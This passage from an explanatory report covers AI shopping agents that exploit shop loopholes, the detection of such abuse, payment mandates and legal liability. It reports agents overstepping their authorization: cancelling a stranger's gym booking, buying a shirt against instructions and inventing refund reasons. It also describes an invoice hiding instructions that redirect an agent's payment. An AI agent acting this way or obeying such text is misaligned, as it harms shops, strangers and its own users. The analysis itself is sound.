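The methods at Grab and Meituan rely on abusers forming groups, and Meituan's system mostly missed small ones. But an agent that finds a loophole during an ordinary errand doesn't need a group. If it saves its user $5 on something the user wanted anyway, there is no colluding driver or reseller to find. Ten thousand such users would cost a shop $50,000 without sharing a device, an address or a group chat.

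An organizer who uses agents to run many accounts would still be vulnerable. Agents reduce the labour of placing orders, but not the cost of the verified accounts or resale channels needed to collect the money, so He and Loh's argument still applies.

Widespread use of one agent could also give shops a new sign of abuse. If thousands of unconnected customers suddenly make the same rare sequence of requests, a popular model may have learned to use a loophole. This pattern would be more useful for finding the loophole than for identifying dishonest customers, since many of the customers may not know what their agents did.

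Honest customers' agents will also set off firms' fraud alarms. Wallarm treats speeds that no person could manage as suspicious, but they are normal for software. He and Loh list non-residential internet addresses among their warning signs, and an agent running in a data centre will have one.

If agents place 10% of the honest orders in the base-rate example and the detector wrongly flags half of those, false alarms rise from 19,900 to about 67,700, and only 6% of flags are correct. The score that Grab used would also become less sensitive. If a warning sign that used to appear in 10% of all trips now appears in half of them, a driver with 360 suspicious trips out of 400 scores 13 instead of 43.

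Shops can reduce this problem by judging agents' orders separately. Pincovski (2026) reports in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* that shops using Spreedly, a payments platform, can now see which orders came from AI shopping agents and set rules for them. They could then compare one agent's behaviour with other agents'. However, knowing that an agent placed an order doesn't show whether the order exploits a loophole.

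### Reading the agent's own record

Whoever runs an agent can see things that a shop can't, including the user's instructions, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Suppose two agents each enter the same pair of coupons. The first writes beforehand that the site offered both codes, and the second writes that the shop has probably forgotten to block the combination. The shop receives identical requests, but the agents' reasoning suggests that only the second was knowingly exploiting a mistake.

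An agent's written reasoning can be misleading or missing. An unaltered log of the agent's actions avoids these problems, but it shows only what the agent did. Such logs can still reveal unintended actions, as they did in Anthropic's July incidents.

Payment companies have concentrated on proving what the user authorized. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of banks warned that agent shopping could outpace consumer protections and industry standards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one such standard. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do.

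Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coat. The shop sends the agent a signed description of the order, including the price. The agent passes it to a trusted screen, which runs on ordinary software instead of a language model, and the user approves two mandates there. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the agent to place this order, and the Payment Mandate authorizes it to pay. A hash ties both mandates to the order. It is a code calculated from the shop's description, and it would no longer match if anyone changed that description. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates and return signed receipts.

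A user who won't be present for the purchase can sign limits in advance, such as a budget. This advance mandate includes the agent's digital key, which the agent uses to sign the final order. The companies involved then check that the order falls within the user's limits. PayPal explains that card issuers and payment networks can also see from the Payment Mandate whether an agent took part and whether the user was present.

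These records are most useful if a customer denies having approved a purchase. Investigators can recalculate the hashes to establish what the user and each company saw. AP2 calls this principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but it verifies only the intent to buy. If an order includes two coupons, the mandates can prove that the user approved the $55 price and that the shop offered it, but not whether the shop meant to let customers combine the coupons or whether the agent knew the shop didn't.

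AP2 defines only these two kinds of mandate, and neither covers refunds. In a refund loop, the refunds that cause the loss would have no mandate, even though every purchase could have a valid one. The specification also doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, how long companies must keep the records, or how an investigator would retrieve them.

Records can also fail to connect with each other. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The agent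 may have used an access permission that the user granted weeks earlier, so the shop had no reason to refuse the order.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, orders and refunds | The shop | What the agent did in the shop's systems |
| Instructions, actions and reasoning | Whoever runs the agent | What the user asked for and what reasons the agent gave |
| Checkout Mandate | The shop and the agent | Which order the user authorized, directly or through limits |
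| Payment Mandate | The agent and the payment companies | Which payment the user authorized, directly or through limits |

The shop sees the requests and the agent's operator sees the reasoning, but neither normally sees both. AP2 is designed to preserve this separation by giving each company only the data it needs. This protects customers' privacy, but the shop can't read the conversation behind a suspicious order. A firm that runs its own agent, however, can compare the agent's reasoning with its own refund records.

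An operator may have little reason to volunteer evidence against its own product or users. The details of the gym booking became public because Andrew shared his chat logs. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, according to Fortune. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the different companies' systems.

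### Whether valid actions can reveal intent

The main disagreement is over whether a firm can tell what someone intended from actions that its systems allowed. People who think it can may point to repetition. The detector in the base-rate example is 45 times as likely to flag an abusive order as an honest one, yet a flagged order has only an 18% chance of being abusive. If 0.5% of customers are abusers and the detector has the same error rates for every order, two independent flags on one customer's orders raise the chance that the customer is an abuser to 91%. An innocent explanation for 11,900 refund claims with fake tracking numbers is hardly credible.

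Repeated flags against the same user are often not independent evidence of abuse. Someone who orders every dress in three sizes may be flagged each month without doing anything wrong. Agents make this problem worse. If an agent combines coupons on 20 orders, the pattern may reflect the model's habits more than the user's intentions, since the user may never have looked at the discounts.

A firm can close a loophole without knowing anyone's intent. Pinduoduo voided its unspent coupons without first working out who had claimed them innocently. Intent matters more when a firm wants to close an account or accuse a customer, since a mistake would mean punishing an honest person.

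Researchers could use shared incident data to test how well actions reveal intent. Each record would need to include the shop's log, the agent's instructions and reasoning, and what the shop had meant to allow. Researchers could then choose pairs of cases in which the agents made similar requests but had different instructions, one from a user who wanted to exploit a loophole and one from a user who didn't know about it. If analysts who saw only the shop's side could usually tell the two apart, transaction data might be enough to establish intent. If they could not, shops would need the operators' records.

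Platforms have not yet published the data needed for this test. Li and colleagues released two weeks of anonymized records covering 5.7 million Meituan users, but these contain transactions, not agents' instructions. Grab did not release its data. Even complete logs would leave some cases unresolved, because a shop may never have decided whether customers could combine two offers.

The results would also depend on how well firms had identified the abusers. In a separate card fraud case at Grab, police had listed only 17% of the users that the system flagged. About 15 months later, He and Loh checked 20 of the unlisted users and found that Grab had deactivated all 20 accounts. From this, they estimated that the system's true precision was at least 87%.

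That check covered only users the system had flagged. To learn what detectors miss, firms would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged orders, including those that agents placed. If 0.5% of orders are abusive and the detector catches 90% of them, a sample of 10,000 unflagged orders would contain only about five abusive ones.

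## When using a loophole is unlawful, and who bears the loss

In deciding whether using a loophole was unlawful, courts have looked at whether the person deceived anyone, knew of the error, broke published terms or entered part of a system that was closed to them. People who profit from a loophole often argue that they had permission because the system allowed what they did. The opposite view is that anyone who knowingly takes what the owner didn't mean to give them is dishonest, whatever the software accepted. Courts have not fully adopted either view. A criminal conviction can mean prison, while a civil court may only order the person to give back the gain.

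A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake may be unable to enforce the sale. In January 2003, the Singapore online shop Digilandmall mistakenly listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The shop's software confirmed the orders automatically, but the courts treated the contracts as void because they found that the buyers had known about the mistake. A buyer who honestly believed the price was a promotion would have had a stronger claim.

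Exploiting a loophole can be unlawful even when the person sincerely believes it is legitimate. In 2012 the gambler Phil Ivey won £7.7 million from a London casino after noticing that the patterns on the backs of its cards were slightly asymmetrical. He pretended to be superstitious so that the croupier would turn the most valuable cards around, which let him recognise them later. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that this was cheating, although Ivey sincerely believed it was not. The judges added that courts should establish what a person knew, then judge their honesty by ordinary people's standards.

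### Fraud without a false statement

The Shanghai court that convicted the KFC students treated their orders as sham transactions. According to Chinese media, it reasoned that the students knew KFC's two ordering channels held conflicting records and used this to get food without paying. The orders therefore counted as deception, even though the software accepted each step. The court also convicted Xu of teaching others a criminal method.

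Chinese lawyers disagree about whether anyone can deceive a machine, and an earlier case led to a conviction for theft rather than fraud. In 2006 a faulty cash machine in Guangzhou deducted one yuan from Xu Ting's account for every 1,000 it paid out. He made 171 withdrawals worth about 175,000 yuan. A court sentenced him to life in prison, but after a public outcry a retrial reduced this to five years. The bank's error helped reduce his sentence but did not make the withdrawals lawful.

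American prosecutors have had more difficulty when nobody made a false statement. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by smart contracts. He bought large amounts of Mango's token on other exchanges, which raised the price the platform's software used to value his holdings. He then borrowed against the inflated value and withdrew the money. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

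Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made false representations to Mango. The platform had no terms forbidding manipulation, and its software lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral. The judge vacated the other two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, which left them free to consider a new trial.

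The ruling therefore doesn't establish that manipulating a price is lawful. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge treated trades on other exchanges differently from conduct on Mango. The way Mango worked could define what its users expected of each other, but not the rules for other markets. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. It is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

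A second American judge reached a similar result in November 2026. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two MIT-educated brothers, took $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain in 2023, and their first trial ended without a verdict. Basis Desk's *Judge Acquits MIT Brothers in $25M MEV Wire Fraud Case* (2026), an AI-generated news article, reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of all charges. She held that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and that exploiting code on a public blockchain is not enough by itself.

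These acquittals would probably give little protection to people who abuse refunds. Anyone could use Mango's software, and it had few written rules, whereas a shop has terms, customer accounts and staff who can explain what a promotion was for. Many of the human schemes, such as the DoorDash fraud and the teenager's cosmetics refunds, also involved plain lies.

### Breaking terms and getting past limits

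A customer who breaks a shop's terms without lying has usually breached a contract. The shop can cancel the order, close the account or sue, but the breach alone is seldom a crime. The US Supreme Court similarly limited the main federal hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence plate database for money, against his department's rules. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database.

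Under that ruling, someone who uses a checkout open to every customer is unlikely to count as a hacker, even if they combine coupons in a way the shop forbids. A missing authorization check is a harder case, because most people would understand that a stranger's booking is off limits even if the server accepts the request. The Supreme Court left open whether a limit must be built into the software or can be set by a contract or policy alone.

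In the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, Congress made it unlawful in itself to circumvent a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or queueing rules. The Act also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it would not apply to a gym class.

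The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act along with the states, did not bring its first cases until 2021, when three New York ticket brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million in total. In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland. It alleged that the firm used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, many of them fictitious or bought from others, to acquire almost 380,000 tickets in about a year. The firm allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per customer.

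Key Investment Group denied using bots, but that may not be a defence, because the Act mentions bots only in its title and prohibits circumvention by any means. An AI agent that evaded a ticket limit for its user could therefore fall under the same rule as a person who did it by hand.

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and profited from the resales. Live Nation rejected the claims. The alleged conduct resembles that of the Massachusetts lottery officials who waived their own sales limit. If a firm tolerates what its rules forbid, it is harder to prove that a customer took something the firm did not mean to give.

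### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered in detail a mistake that no person noticed until software had completed the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. A program priced these orders by checking other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped creating orders between ether and bitcoin. Nobody noticed because the warning for such faults was disabled.

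Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran low. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The offers it found came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at 10 bitcoins each whenever there were too few orders to calculate a normal price.

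The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins per ether, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". A warning on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the warning was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a term, such as the price, and the other party actually knew about it. Judges may also set a contract aside in equity, on grounds of fairness, if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

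Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They held that the customers had not been mistaken about the price, because both sides' programs had worked as written. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract rather than its terms. The majority then considered whether B2C2 had the knowledge the defence would require if the mistake did count.

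No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of the program. They could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the price of 10 bitcoins, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

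Knowledge gained later also counted, up to the moment of each trade. Otherwise, someone could discover an error and leave a program running to exploit it. But Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program working and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he did not learn of the fault until the next morning. He then emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought a man who had planned to exploit such a fault would not have reacted this way. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate argument that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust for it.

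Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He reasoned that any reasonable trader who had known what was happening would have recognised a serious error, as Boonen did when he saw the results. Nobody had claimed that reversing the trades would harm an innocent third party.

### When the software chooses the means

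The majority's reasoning is difficult to apply to a language model. The majority stressed that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to changing conditions, but people use AI agents because the agents can. In the gym case, Anthropic trained the model, OpenClaw's developers wrote the program around it, and Andrew gave the agent an errand. None of them wrote an instruction to cancel a stranger's booking, so there might be no programmer who foresaw the cancellation.

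If nobody's knowledge counted, users could keep windfalls their agents obtained from obvious mistakes. The trial judge in the Quoine case expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own", but he did not have to decide how.

Judges could look at what the user knew. The majority's rule about later knowledge would cover someone who reads their agent's report that a shop is refunding too much and tells the agent to continue. The Singapore Court of Appeal also treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so a user who deliberately ignored an obvious error would count as knowing about it. But this approach would not cover a user who honestly never looked.

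The law could also treat an agent's knowledge as its user's, much as it often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer. If an agent wrote that a shop had probably forgotten to block a pair of coupons, that note would count against its user. However, this rule would give people who run agents a reason to keep fewer records.

Under Mance's test, a court does not have to decide what the software knew. The test would work well for a price 250 times the market rate, because that is obviously an error. It would be less useful for the order in which two coupons cut the price from $100 to $55, since a reasonable shopper might think the shop was running a generous sale.

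### Firms and their own agents

A firm usually can't avoid responsibility for its agent by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot replied that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

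Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

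The decision is limited, partly because Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence. Moffatt also won because it was reasonable for him to believe the chatbot. The man who talked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering him a Tahoe for $1 would have trouble showing that he reasonably believed the offer, and the dealer could argue, as Digilandmall did, that the buyer knew the price was not meant seriously. A firm is therefore more likely to bear the loss when its agent misleads an honest customer than when a customer manipulates the agent.

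If the agent has already paid a refund, though, the firm has to recover the money. That may not be worthwhile for small sums, even when the firm is legally entitled to them.

### Whether anyone committed an offence at the gym

The gym incident raises the reverse problem, because the agent harmed a stranger while acting for a customer. Tiarsmith (2026) argues in *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* that there was no criminal intent and no breach of Andrew's authorization, since he was a paying member with a legitimate request. But his membership did not let him cancel anyone else's booking.

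Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told ABC News that software is not a legal person under Australian law. According to Tiarsmith, Delaney thinks liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent framework, the model's developer or the operator of the faulty booking system. Delaney called this an "unknown area of liability".

If Andrew's account of events is accurate, a criminal case against him looks weak. One Australian federal offence covers accessing or changing restricted data without authorization, but only if the person intends the access or change and knows it is unauthorized. Andrew learned about the cancellation afterwards and tried to reverse it. He also reported the flaw to the software provider in an email that the agent drafted and he reviewed. The offence protects only data behind an access control system, so a court would also have to decide whether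 the gym's login qualified, even though its server did not check who was cancelling a booking.

The case would be stronger against a user who knew the agent was likely to cancel other people's bookings and told it to go ahead. A civil claim might not require intent, because the stranger could argue that someone had been careless. The user might have given the agent too much freedom, its developers might have known that it took risky actions, and the gym's supplier had left out a basic check. Nobody is likely to test these arguments in court, because the loss was one place in an exercise class.

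Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against such claims by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. The law could matter most when there are many small losses. A shop that lost $5 to each of 10,000 customers would probably not sue them individually, but it might sue the company whose agent they all used.

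### When an agent buys or pays wrongly

Payment rules mainly determine whether the customer or the bank bears the cost of a bad payment. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, reports that banks in the United States currently treat an agent's purchase as one the customer authorized. It compares the agent to someone who has borrowed the customer's credit card, and says American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. Its main source is Aaron Painter, who runs an identity verification company, so he benefits from concern about these purchases.

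The comparison has some basis in federal rules on debit payments. If a customer gives someone a card or login, payments by that person generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. But the rule refers to a "person", so it is unclear how it applies to software.

Banks have warned about agents. Revell reports that the coalition behind the September 2026 warning thought shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. In October, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned of "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". His remark appears in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank.

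Arzu Abbasova imagines a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. British law provides two ways to recover such money, but neither clearly applies.

Banks must refund unauthorized payments, but a customer can consent to payments in advance. If a business's AI agent pays an invoice that someone has tampered with, the bank could argue that the business consented when it gave the agent permission to pay invoices. The business could reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever tampered with the invoice.

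Since October 2024, British rules have also required reimbursement when a fraudster tricks a consumer, charity or very small business into authorizing a payment. But the rules define this as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software. RUSI concludes that such a payment may qualify neither for this protection, which requires that a person was deceived, nor for the first kind, which covers only unauthorized payments.

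This may affect few people so far. The department store John Lewis says AI agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. But an agent can pay the wrong firm even without hidden instructions. In June 2026 a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was recommending fake copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's closed website.

None of these rules settles who pays when an agent takes too much from an honest shop. A signed mandate under Google's payments protocol would not make it lawful to exploit a discount. The shop bears the loss at first and has to rely on its terms or the law of mistake to recover it.

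### Intent when the user asked only for a result

Most of these rules depend on what a person knew or intended, which is unclear when the user chose the goal but the agent chose how to reach it.

| Rule | Usual mental element | What is unclear with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Intent to deceive | The user wanted a refund, but the agent made up the reason for it |
| Unauthorized access | Intent, and often knowledge that the access is unauthorized | Only the agent had seen that a check was missing |
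| BOTS Act | Civil penalties require actual or fairly implied knowledge | The user knew the ticket limit, but not how the agent got around it |
| Contract made by mistake | The other party knew of the mistake, or should have known | The agent recognised the error, but the user never saw the price |
| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care | Nobody has settled how closely a user should supervise an agent |

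The user's instructions would often help show what they intended. Someone who asks for a blue coat in a medium has shown no intention to exploit the shop, while someone who asks an agent to find a refund error and repeat it clearly has. An instruction to get the lowest price by any means is harder to judge, because people say such things to human assistants without expecting them to cheat. A court might ask whether the user realised that the agent could break rules and accepted that risk. That is enough for some offences, but not for those that require actual knowledge.

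What the user does afterwards may be easier to prove. In England, a person who receives money through someone else's mistake and has a legal duty to return it can commit theft by dishonestly keeping it. A user who learns from the agent's report that a shop refunded $100 for a $70 coat could be guilty of theft if they dishonestly keep the extra $30, even if they were innocent when the agent made the claim.
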